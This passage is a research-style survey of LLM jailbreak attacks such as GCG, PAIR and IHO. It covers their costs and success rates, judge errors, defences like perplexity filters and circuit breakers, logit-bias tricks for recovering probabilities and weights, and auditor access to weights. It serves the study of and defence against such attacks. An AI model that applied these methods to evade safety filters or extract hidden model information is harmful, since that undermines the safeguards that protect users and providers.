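Hardware and model services can be compared in dollars. At an illustrative rent of $1 per GPU-hour, AttnGCG's 21 minutes per request would cost about 36 cents. The fees in Martignago and colleagues' comparison exclude the cost of the GPU that ran the target model, so they understate the cost of the two fuzzers.

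*The Trojan Example* (2025) calculates the price of attacking a closed model from token counts. With GPT-4o as the target, each round cost 0.36 cents for the target's reply and 0.01 cents for the attacker model's rewriting. Five rounds, including preparation, cost 1.85 cents. This is the cost per attempt, although the paper describes it as the cost per jailbreak. At a success rate of 70%, for example, each success would cost 2.6 cents. Nearly all of the money went on the target, so in this case the number of target calls would be a good guide to the price.

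These tiny amounts are for attacks on single requests, but an attacker may prefer to pay more for a prompt that works on many. In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues) estimated the price of such a universal jailbreak for four leading models. It counted a prompt design as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

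The program built 1,000 designs at random from a collection of known techniques. It used a model's replies only to decide whether to keep testing a design, not to improve it. It first tried each design on eight requests per area, then tested those that succeeded on at least half of them on 24 more, and ran the remaining designs on the full set of 72. Testing all 1,000 designs on every request would have taken 360,000 attempts per model, while the first round took 40,000.

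The average cost of finding a universal jailbreak was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The program found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so Timm and colleagues could give only a lower limit on the cost for those models. The estimates assume that the attacker already has the researchers' tools, and the researchers recommend using them to compare models more than as actual prices. The estimates also exclude attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which might find a jailbreak at a different cost or in models where this search found none.

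Expert knowledge reduced the search far more than the testing scheme could. When experts chose how to combine the techniques, 385 of 500 designs were universal for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 63 and 18 of the 1,000 random designs. An attacker would need to try about 16 random designs to find a universal one for Grok 4.5, but only 1.3 expert designs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures are 56 and 2.2. These figures leave out the experts' time and experience, just as a count of FLOPs or target calls leaves out the work of writing a template by hand.

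## Attack success rates compared

GCG succeeds more often than PAIR in some studies and less often in others, even on the same target model. Chao and colleagues got both results in one paper. Their main comparison used the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, and an appendix used 50 requests from AdvBench, the older set that Zou and colleagues published with GCG.

| Requests | Target model | GCG | PAIR |
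|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Vicuna-13B | 56% | 88% |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-2-7B | 2% | 4% |
| AdvBench | Vicuna-13B | 98% | 100% |
| AdvBench | Llama-2-7B | 54% | 10% |

On JailbreakBench, PAIR succeeded clearly more often than GCG on Vicuna, and both attacks rarely succeeded on Llama-2. On AdvBench, both attacks almost always succeeded on Vicuna, but GCG succeeded more than five times as often as PAIR on Llama-2. The experiments differed in PAIR's attacker model as well as in their requests, with Mixtral used on JailbreakBench and Vicuna on AdvBench. Chao and colleagues also report that GCG used 256,000 calls per success on JailbreakBench but 5,120 on AdvBench, exactly one-fiftieth as many. They may have searched for one suffix for all 50 AdvBench requests and divided the calls among them.

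GCG has to rely on transfer to attack closed models. Of the prompts that had worked on Vicuna, 27% of PAIR's and 4% of GCG's also worked on GPT-4. On GPT-3.5, 52% of PAIR's and 57% of GCG's worked.

In 2024, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues released HarmBench to make comparisons more uniform, with a fixed set of requests and a classifier to judge the replies. Studies using its requests still disagree. Boreiko and colleagues found that GCG succeeded more often than PAIR, while the paper introducing adversarial reasoning found the opposite on Llama-3-8B.

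*A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 60 requests and concluded that white-box attacks do worse than ready-made templates.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 55% | 28% |
| TAP | 83% | 38% |
| PAIR | 95% | 73% |
| Collection of 78 templates | 100% | 83% |

Xu and colleagues gave the templates far more tries, sending 385 template prompts per request, of which only 3.3% worked on Llama-2. On Vicuna, they limited GCG to 75 steps instead of the usual 500. They scored 882 prompts from GCG, of which 14.1% worked, and 2,715 from PAIR, of which 14.8% worked. PAIR's large lead on Vicuna could therefore come mostly from having three times as many prompts.

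The 73% for PAIR on Llama-2 is harder to explain, because Chao and colleagues reached only 4% with a similar number of tries. Xu and colleagues counted 119 of PAIR's 4,300 prompts as successful. Their judge, a fine-tuned classifier, was right 92% of the time. If it wrongly accepted only 2% of failed replies, a request with 72 failed tries would have a 77% chance of counting as a success. Xu and colleagues checked samples of the labels by hand, so the true error rate may be smaller. Chao and colleagues also gave Llama-2 its developer's standard safety instructions, which probably made it harder to attack.

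### Larger comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 17 attacks on nine models with 160 questions. Their published average success rates are 57% for GCG, 64% for PAIR and 65% for TAP, but the ranking changes when all three attacks are compared on the same models. GCG's average covers only the five models whose weights they could use, while the averages for PAIR and TAP also include four models they treated as closed. PAIR averaged 78% on those four.

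| Attack | Vicuna | ChatGLM3 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 52% | 38% | 31% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| PAIR | 76% | 54% | 48% | 46% | 41% | 53% |
| TAP | 74% | 76% | 44% | 47% | 43% | 57% |
| GCG | 87% | 44% | 56% | 51% | 48% | 57% |
| Random search with a template | 100% | 93% | 88% | 88% | 55% | 85% |

GCG and TAP have the same success rate, and PAIR's is slightly lower. The ranking also depends on the subject. On Llama 3.1, PAIR succeeded on 50% of questions about illegal activities and GCG on 27%, but for malicious software GCG reached 60% and PAIR 30%. Each subject had only ten questions, so these gaps may be partly due to chance.

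*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard black-box attack and compares it with older ones. Each attack could generate 512 replies per request, and a success needed a score above 0.8 from StrongREJECT, an automated judge that scores replies from 0 to 1. The paper reports results for 60 of the JailbreakBench requests separately from the other 40. The figures below combine the successes from both groups, out of 100 requests.

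| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Random changes to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73 | 67 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 | 84 | 54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56 | 36 | 73 |

When both attacks were allowed the same number of replies, GCG did at least as well as PAIR on all three models. With its usual, smaller budget, PAIR did worse, succeeding on 43, 59 and 19 requests. The limit covers only generated replies, not the many loss calculations in a GCG run. On Llama 3, random changes beat both attacks without using feedback to write any of the prompts.

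*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested GCG on newer models. As judged by GPT-4o, GCG succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests against Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% against Llama 3.2 1B and 4.0% against gpt-oss-20b. The paper concludes that larger models resist GCG better, but the three models come from different developers and had different safety training, so size is only one possible cause. Each run also tested only about 20,000 candidate prompts, compared with 256,000 in Chao and colleagues' main experiment, and a longer run might do better on the largest model.

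### Thirty attacks in one test system

The largest comparison under uniform conditions, *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), leaves out gradient attacks. Fang, Zheng and colleagues built a system in which language models read a paper about a jailbreak, write code for the attack and check the code against the paper. They reproduced 30 attacks this way, and the success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, with about as many higher as lower. They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge.

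Success rates varied widely between attacks on the same model. On GPT-5.1, the average was 29.5%, but six attacks never succeeded and one reached 94%. On gpt-oss-120b, the average was 9% and half of the attacks never succeeded, but Mousetrap, which hides the request in a puzzle for the model to decode, reached 82%. A tester who tried only a few attacks could easily have concluded that either model was safe.

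Fang and colleagues also grouped the attacks by how they search. Six of them, including PAIR and TAP, use the target's replies to improve the prompt. Five others generate several prompts independently and keep any that work. On GPT-4, the attacks with feedback had an average success rate of 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for the independent ones. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with 26.8% for feedback and 50.9% for independent sampling. The researchers infer that the value of feedback depends on the target, and suggest in their slides that it helps only when a model's refusals are informative or when small changes to a prompt can bring it closer to success.

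The evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest. Two of the five independent attacks are versions of the same method, JAIL-CON, and they reached 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three must then have averaged about 23%, slightly less than the attacks with feedback. So the reversal depends on JAIL-CON's unusually effective way of disguising requests. A better test would use the same disguise with and without feedback.

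### Tries and stopping rules

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates are unsound. It says a comparison is meaningful only if both rates describe the same quantity (conceptual coherence) and each measures that quantity accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial would lack conceptual coherence if it compared two-year survival with a new drug to three-year survival with an old one.

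Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in a published comparison of GCG with Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies how the software picks each token of the reply. The attack's developers reported success rates on Llama-2-13B of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. But they generated 392 replies to each request and scored the one that looked most harmful, while they scored GCG on one reply to its final suffix. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest comparing the 392 replies with replies to 392 of the 500 suffixes GCG produces during its run.

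In a repeat of part of the experiment, the average chance of success on a single reply stayed near 20% under most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose as the replies became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success per reply for many requests, but raised it for others from almost zero to a small chance, which is enough when there are 49 tries.

Stopping rules also affect success rates. PAIR stops as soon as its judge classifies a reply as a jailbreak, so an attack counts as a success if any one of up to 90 replies passes. Researchers can score GCG on its final suffix alone or on every suffix produced during the search. Scoring every suffix can raise the success rate but cannot lower it.

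Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone succeeds. They sent Chu and colleagues' 160 questions to Llama-2-7B unchanged, 50 times each, with very random sampling. Their judge accepted at least one reply for 83% of the questions. In Chu and colleagues' own tests on this model, GCG reached 56%, PAIR 48% and random search 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, a new attack that keeps its best reply from many tries should at least beat plain repetition.

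### The choice of requests

Plain repetition did so well partly because many of the questions are mild, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten questions on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it for one question, clearly comply for two, and be borderline for the other seven. Chu and colleagues found that, without any attack, models answered 3% of the questions about illegal activities and 94% of those about disclosing the use of AI.

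Questions that a model answers without any attack raise every attack's success rate and make the attacks look more alike. Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions without an attack, and one attack succeeds on 20% of the rest while another succeeds on 50%. The overall success rates are then 52% and 70%, although the second attack gets past refusals two and a half times as often.

### Errors by the judge

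If a judge recognises a share TPR of real jailbreaks and wrongly accepts a share FPR of harmless replies, the success rate it reports for single replies is on average

reported ASR = TPR · a + FPR · (1 − a)

where a is the true rate. The two shares that Chao and colleagues measured for six judges show how much the choice of judge alone can change a result.

| Judge | Reported ASR if the true rate is 50% | Reported ASR if the true rate is 5% |
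|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55% | 20% |
| Keyword check | 54% | 26% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 41% | 14% |
| Llama Guard | 30% | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 9% |
| Small fine-tuned classifier (BERT) | 15% | 5% |

Missed jailbreaks are the judge's more serious error when the target model is easy to attack, but false alarms matter more when the model is robust, because nearly all of its replies are harmless. A judge's error rates also depend on the kind of reply, and it will rarely mistake a plain refusal for a jailbreak. If Llama Guard had wrongly accepted 7% of Llama-2's refusals, PAIR would have appeared to succeed on almost every request instead of 4%, because it makes many attempts per request.

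A judge can bias a comparison between two models or two attacks even when it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two models. Differences in reply length may also bias comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues found that measured success falls as the target generates more text, which Chouldechova and colleagues think could partly reflect the judge's errors.

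Judging errors can affect the comparison between gradient-based and response-based attacks, because the two produce different prompts. GCG's odd suffixes may lead a model to write confused text that a judge mistakes for a harmful answer, which would favour GCG. PAIR benefits when a judge doesn't notice that a prompt has drifted off topic.

In June 2026, Limbach and colleagues measured how much false alarms add when an attack has many tries. One of them labelled a sample of replies that the judge had accepted, without knowing which attack or model had produced them. They used the share that was really harmful, p, to correct the success rate:

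corrected ASR = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ over all requests

K is the number of replies to a request that the judge accepted. If only 30% of accepted replies are harmful, a request with one accepted reply counts as 0.3 of a success, and a request with ten counts as 0.97. In the worst case, the judge overstated the success rate by 213%, which would turn a true 15% into 47%. Even the corrected figure may be too high, because the formula treats errors as independent, but the judge may wrongly accept all ten replies to a request for the same reason.

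### Instructions, code and the age of the model

Many chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the attack prompts fixed and changed only these instructions. The instructions asked the target to take on one of five personalities, such as a conscientious one, without mentioning safety. At least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack. The largest increase was for the random search attack on Llama-2-7B, from 2% to 58%. But AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% with no personality to as low as 2% with one. Plain harmful requests failed in all of these conditions, so the personalities alone didn't disable the model's safety training.

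The starting figure of 2% is itself surprising, because Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search reached about 50% on this model even without self-transfer.

Small differences in code may account for some of the gaps between studies. Fang and colleagues reproduced five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code as a guide. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. The code mostly supplied details that the papers had left out, such as default settings, prompt format and when to retry.

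Success rates also go out of date. The reproduced version of TAP succeeded on 86% of requests against GPT-4o but on none against GPT-5.1. Most direct comparisons of GCG and PAIR use models from 2023 and 2024, such as Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3. These comparisons are better evidence of how the two attacks compare on lightly protected models than of how often either would succeed today.

### Models with added defences

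A perplexity filter rejects prompts to which a language model assigns low probability, including most of those with GCG suffixes. When Chao and colleagues added one to Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 56% to 3%, while PAIR's fell only from 88% to 81%. With SmoothLLM, a defence that makes random changes to several copies of the prompt and compares the replies, GCG's success rate fell to 5% and PAIR's to 39%.

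Chu and colleagues tested eight defences, separately and together. The averages for GCG again cover five models and the others nine.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Random search with a template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 64% | 65% | 87% |
| Perplexity filter | 9% | 64% | 65% | 87% |
| Prompt-Guard | 12% | 56% | 59% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 17% | 33% | 38% | 10% |
| All eight defences | 2% | 16% | 19% | 0% |

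Prompt-Guard, a small classifier that checks prompts, completely stopped random search, the strongest attack. Random search uses much the same handwritten template each time, so a classifier can learn to recognise it. PAIR and TAP write a new prompt in ordinary English for each attempt, so a filter has less to recognise.

These results exaggerate the weakness of gradient attacks if the attacker can prepare for the defence. Chao and colleagues found their prompts on undefended models before sending them to the defended ones. An attacker who knows about a perplexity filter can adapt the search to it, as Boreiko and colleagues did with random search.

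Other defences change the model itself. Limbach and colleagues tested three of them on Llama 3 8B: circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and continuous adversarial training. Latent adversarial training teaches a model to refuse while the developer disturbs its internal values, and continuous adversarial training does the same while the developer disturbs its input embeddings. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 100 requests, again with up to 512 replies for each request. Inpainting and IHO both write prompts with a diffusion language model, which fills in missing tokens in any order. Inpainting uses the model without further training.

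| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Inpainting | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 36 | 55 | 76 |
| Circuit breakers | 0 | 8 | 29 | 66 |
| Latent adversarial training | 10 | 8 | 19 | 51 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 1 | 16 | 16 | 55 |
| Circuit breakers and a detector | Not possible | 4 | 16 | 44 |

Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO) is Limbach and colleagues' own attack. It trains the attacker model in cycles. In each cycle, the attacker writes prompts, the target replies, and a judge scores the replies. IHO then pairs high-scoring prompts with low-scoring ones and adjusts the attacker's weights to make the higher-scoring prompt in each pair more likely. IHO never uses the target's weights or probabilities.

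Comparing IHO with Inpainting gives some of the clearest evidence that verdicts are useful. On the 40 requests that IHO hadn't seen in training, IHO succeeded against circuit breakers on 72% and Inpainting succeeded on 25%. Both had the same number of tries and started from the same attacker model. But IHO's training used extra replies to other requests, and the researchers also shortened the prompts, so verdicts may not explain the whole gain. IHO's score also benefits from using the same judge in training and testing. Correcting the score with human labels lowered it, especially against circuit breakers, but it stayed well above Inpainting's.

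Against circuit breakers, ordinary GCG failed completely and PAIR did badly, but the REINFORCE version of GCG did much better than ordinary GCG. Gradients can therefore still be useful against this defence. On a hardened model, how an attack uses its feedback can matter more than whether it receives gradients or responses.

Limbach and colleagues also tested a separate detector that replaces harmful replies with a fixed refusal. No derivative passes through that replacement, so they couldn't run GCG. The fixed refusal also gives an attacker model nothing to interpret. On Qwen2.5-7B, the detector cut PAIR's successes from 84 to 22, while IHO still had 59. Against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with an undisclosed detector, IHO succeeded on 85% of requests with 128 tries each, before correction for the judge's errors, and Inpainting succeeded on 27.5%.

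A defence can help against one kind of attack and not another. For example, safety training on Qwen3-4B lowered PAIR's success rate while GCG's rose. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of the defences tested.

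## Who can obtain each signal

Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can obtain every signal in this comparison, while everyone else gets only what the developer chooses to return.

| Signal | What it requires | Developer | Appointed auditor | User of open weights | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Weights, and memory for a backward pass | Yes | If the developer agrees | Yes | No |
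| Token probabilities | Weights, or an interface that returns them | Yes | If the developer agrees | Yes | For some models |
| Full reasoning | Weights, or an interface that returns it | Yes | If the developer agrees | Yes | From some providers |
| Reply text | Ordinary use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within limits |
| Verdict | A reply and a judge, or a filter that reveals its decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

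People who can download a model's weights may still lack the memory to compute gradients. Martignago and colleagues' gradient search on a model with 8 billion parameters used up to 42 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one large GPU. But NVIDIA's *deepseek v4 pro 0813* lists 1.65 trillion parameters for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would need 21 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and a backward pass needs more memory for intermediate results. Many people who can download such a model will have to compute gradients on a smaller one.

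### What providers return in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without support for token probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that developers can't request them when a model reasons before it answers. Developers can't turn reasoning off on Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that those two can still return probabilities.

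| Models | Token probabilities | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Summary at most |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently, with reasoning off | Summary at most |
| Claude 5 and later | No | Hidden by default, summary on request |
| Gemini 3 series | No | Summary on request |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Computable from the weights | Full text |
| gpt-oss | Computable from the weights | Full text |

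The entry for Claude's probabilities is based on Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers customers who use Claude through OpenAI's software. The service ignores their requests for probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty.

Probabilities would be less useful to an attacker on a reasoning model anyway. Such a model writes a reasoning text r before its reply, so the probability of an opening y after a prompt x is

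p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r), summed over all reasoning texts r

A service that returned probabilities for the visible reply would give only p(y | x, r), where r is the one reasoning text it had sampled. For the chatbot that won't write limericks, "Sure" might have a probability of 0.0001 if the reasoning ended in a refusal and 0.9 if it ended in a decision to help. The same prompt could produce either number, so an attacker would need many calls to estimate the average over reasoning texts.

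Customers now mostly cannot see a model's raw reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. The newer Claude models return no reasoning text unless the customer asks for a summary, which a different model writes. Several of them may also refuse prompts meant to elicit their reasoning in the reply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide centred on GPT-5.5, describes a similar arrangement, in which some customers must verify their organisation before they can see summaries. Google also offers summaries on request. DeepSeek, however, returns the chain of thought alongside the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode*. OpenAI's open-weight models also produce readable reasoning, as *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains.

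An attacker may still learn a good deal from a summary. Anthropic aims to preserve the key ideas, and the key idea of a refusal is the reason for it, which an attacker model such as PAIR's looks for. Kaneko and Baldwin found that attacks needed far fewer calls when reasoning was visible, but they didn't test summaries. OpenAI and Google also report how many tokens of reasoning each reply used, which might help an attacker identify prompts that a model was less sure how to handle.

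Some providers have also removed the settings, such as temperature, that control how random a model's replies are. Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and Anthropic's models since Claude 4.7 have in effect worked at a fixed temperature of 1. An attacker can no longer make these models' replies nearly repeatable in order to compare two prompts, or make them more random as Generation Exploitation did.

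### Limits on calls

API providers limit how many requests customers can send. OpenAI sets its limits by usage tier (Build, Launch or Grow) and moves organisations up as they buy more credit. If traffic grows too quickly, the API returns an error instead of a reply. These limits matter little to PAIR, which makes 90 calls per harmful request, but much more to PAL, which used up to 25,000.

Filters add a second kind of limit. OpenAI runs classifiers for cyber and biological misuse while GPT-5.6 is writing, and these can pause a reply for several seconds or block it. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can label each request with a code for the end user who sent it, and a dashboard shows them which codes had requests blocked. This makes it easier to single out an attacker who works through someone else's application. Providers can also suspend accounts, as He and colleagues point out.

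Since June 2026, OpenAI customers have been able to request moderation scores along with a reply. These scores rate the prompt and the reply for harmful content, so an attacker can use them as graded feedback without running a separate judge model. A judge model could work out most of the same information from the text.

### How customers lost token probabilities

In December 2023, OpenAI's chat interface could return the log-probability of each token in a reply, along with up to five of the most likely tokens at each position (OpenAI, *Using logprobs*, 2023). Customers could also set a logit bias, a number added to a token's logit to make the token more or less likely.

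Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used these two features to recover part of a model's weights in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A language model's last layer multiplies a hidden state of h numbers by a matrix to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so the logits can't all vary independently. In a toy model with three tokens and a hidden state of one number, every list of logits is a multiple of the same three weights. If one prompt gives (2, 4, 6) and another gives (3, 6, 9), an outsider can tell that h is 1 and that the weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3.

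In a real model, the number of independent lists stops growing once it reaches h, and the matrix can then be recovered from the lists up to a similar ambiguity. The interface showed only the top few tokens, so the researchers used the bias to move other tokens into the top few, a few at a time. They recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000.

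A token gradient has to pass through every layer, so one layer is not enough to compute it, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer. But the same trick helps a jailbreak attacker who wants the probability of a particular opening. If "Sure" isn't among the top five tokens, the attacker can add a bias to put it there and then subtract the bias's effect.

If a service hides the probabilities but still accepts logit biases, an attacker can work out the differences between logits. Suppose the limerick chatbot begins with "I" with a probability of 0.9 and with "Sure" with a probability of 0.02. Their logits then differ by ln(0.9 / 0.02), or about 3.8. If the service always returns the most likely token, a bias of 3.7 on "Sure" leaves the first word unchanged, while a bias of 3.9 changes it. An attacker can find the difference by trying different biases and reading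 only the text. Carlini and colleagues' most precise method of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the 0.25 needed by their best method with probabilities.

The researchers told the companies about the attack before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block it or raise its cost. OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining two features that together gave the probabilities of tokens in the prompt. With both, an attacker could have appended the chosen opening of a response to a prompt and obtained its token-forcing loss in one call.

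This work alone doesn't explain why providers later withdrew token probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in July 2025, more than a year after the paper. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that their requests had stopped working overnight. When a developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a bug, a reply on Google's forum said the change was intentional. At OpenAI, access seems to depend on whether the model is a reasoning model. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the loss back to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model.

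Full reasoning became harder to obtain over the same period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but Amazon's cloud customers had to contact their account team to get Claude 4's, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*.

### Withholding information as a defence

Withholding a signal makes an attack more expensive and easier for the provider to notice, because the attacker may need a thousand calls instead of a hundred. Sometimes that is enough protection, but the model remains vulnerable to the same prompts. Research on image classifiers showed that developers can easily mistake a missing signal for a robust model.

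Many early defences for classifiers stopped gradient attacks by spoiling the gradient. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, distinguishes three ways in which this happens:

- The defence includes a step that has no useful derivative, which shatters the gradient.
- The defence adds randomness, so the gradient changes from one run to the next.
- The defence passes the input through a network many times, which makes the gradient explode or shrink to almost nothing.

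Rounding a filter's score hides the gradient but gives little protection. Suppose a filter gives each prompt a danger score, rounds it to one decimal place and blocks the prompt if the result is 0.5 or above. A prompt that scores 0.62 is rounded to 0.6 and blocked. A tiny change to the prompt leaves the rounded score at 0.6, so the gradient is zero and an attack that uses it has no direction to follow. But an attacker who ignores the rounding can follow the gradient of the original score until the prompt scores 0.44, which rounds to 0.4 and passes.

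*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) presents a technique for bypassing each of the three kinds. The techniques circumvented seven of the nine defences they were tested on, all of which had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference.

The parallel with a closed language model isn't exact, because those attackers could examine the whole defence and repair the gradient, while a customer of a closed model has no gradient to repair. This protects the model for as long as its weights stay secret, but prompts found on open models sometimes transfer to closed ones, and other attacks don't need the gradient. Limbach and colleagues' detector, for example, made GCG impossible to run, but their own attack, which learns from verdicts, still often got past it. A developer who treats GCG's failure as evidence of safety in such a case is repeating the mistake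 of 2018.

Hiding information also hurts legitimate users. Dong promoted token probabilities as a way to see the likely alternatives to a model's output and to build more reliable applications, and developers on the forums used them to estimate how confident a model was. Carlini and colleagues list legitimate uses of logit bias, such as restricting a model's output to certain words. They expect that hiding logits completely may be hard in the long run, partly because the public wants them. Outside researchers can also no longer run attacks based on loss values against the models that most people use.

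Withholding probabilities is reasonable as one layer of protection, particularly against large automated searches, but it shouldn't count towards a model's robustness. A developer can measure robustness only by giving its own testers every signal it hides from customers.

### What an auditor can find with the weights

An outside auditor normally has much less access than the developer's staff. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this makes audits much weaker than they could be. An auditor can use a model's replies to prove that a failure exists, but no finite number of replies can rule one out without further assumptions about the model.

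Access to the weights gives an auditor several other kinds of evidence. Gradient attacks find strings of odd tokens that people and attacker models are unlikely to write. Fine-tuning can show whether a model that refuses a request is capable of fulfilling it. Several studies that Casper and colleagues cite removed most of a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. A model that refuses every prompt in a test may therefore become dangerous once someone steals the weights or gets permission to fine-tune it.

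An auditor can also disturb a model's internal values directly instead of searching for a prompt that does so. Internal values vary smoothly, so gradients work much better on them than on tokens. If a thorough search finds no disturbance of a given size that makes the model comply, prompts that shift the values by less than that probably won't make it comply either. The test can raise false alarms, because it may find disturbances that no prompt can produce.

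Casper and colleagues illustrate what internal values can reveal with the example of an auditor checking whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. Comparing replies can turn up cases where it does. But if a classifier trained on the model's internal values can't tell conservative users from liberal ones, the model probably isn't using that information. This is stronger evidence than a set of unbiased replies, although a better classifier might detect a difference that the first one missed.

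An auditor who sees only replies can't test a system's jailbreak defenses separately. A refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. If only the filter is blocking harmful requests, an attacker who gets past it will reach an unprotected model.

Casper and colleagues' claim that white-box attacks are more effective is better supported for images than for language models. They acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and some later comparisons have found GCG more effective than PAIR while others have found the reverse. The arguments from fine-tuning and internal values don't depend on which attack is more effective.

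*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by contrast, treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. With black-box access, auditors can apply the same test to any model, the risk of a leak is lower, and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. A gradient attack on bare weights leaves out the filters, system prompt and call limits that a real attacker would face, and so may find weaknesses that no customer could exploit. The paper leaves open when an audit needs stronger access. For jailbreaks, black-box tests measure how hard the product is to attack today, while gradient attacks measure how much of that difficulty would survive a leak of the weights or a failure of the filter.

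### Keeping the weights secret during an audit

Developers object to deeper access mainly because their models might leak, which would reveal trade secrets and could let others misuse the models. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard.

One technical arrangement, called de facto white-box access, lets auditors run gradient attacks, fine-tuning and other tests through an interface without copying the weights. In one version, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to the developer to run on the real one.

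Such an interface needs careful design because some outputs, such as token gradients, reveal the weights indirectly. Each entry in a token gradient is the product g(t) · e(v), where e(v) is a token's embedding, so the gradient's rows lie in a low-dimensional space, as the logits do in Carlini and colleagues' attack. For a model with embeddings of 4,096 numbers, an auditor with a 20-token suffix could in principle recover the whole embedding table, up to the same ambiguity, from about 205 full gradients. GCG uses only a shortlist from each gradient, so the interface could run the search internally and return only the finished prompts, which would reveal far less and still show whether the attack works.

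The physical safeguard is to bring auditors to the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities this way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site access gives auditors more freedom than an interface does, but it costs more.

The legal safeguards come from financial auditing, where auditors sign confidentiality agreements and the law restricts conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. They concede that, without new laws, a company may have less control over visiting auditors than over its own staff.

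In January 2024, the outside audits of leading models that Casper and colleagues knew of relied on black-box access and limited documentation. Casper and colleagues call on auditors to state what access they had, because a result is hard to interpret without it. This applies equally to government institutes. If the UK AI Security Institute's testers saw only replies, an attacker with stolen weights might need much less time than the jailbreaking times it reported. An ordinary customer would probably need more time than reported if the testers also saw a filter's scores.
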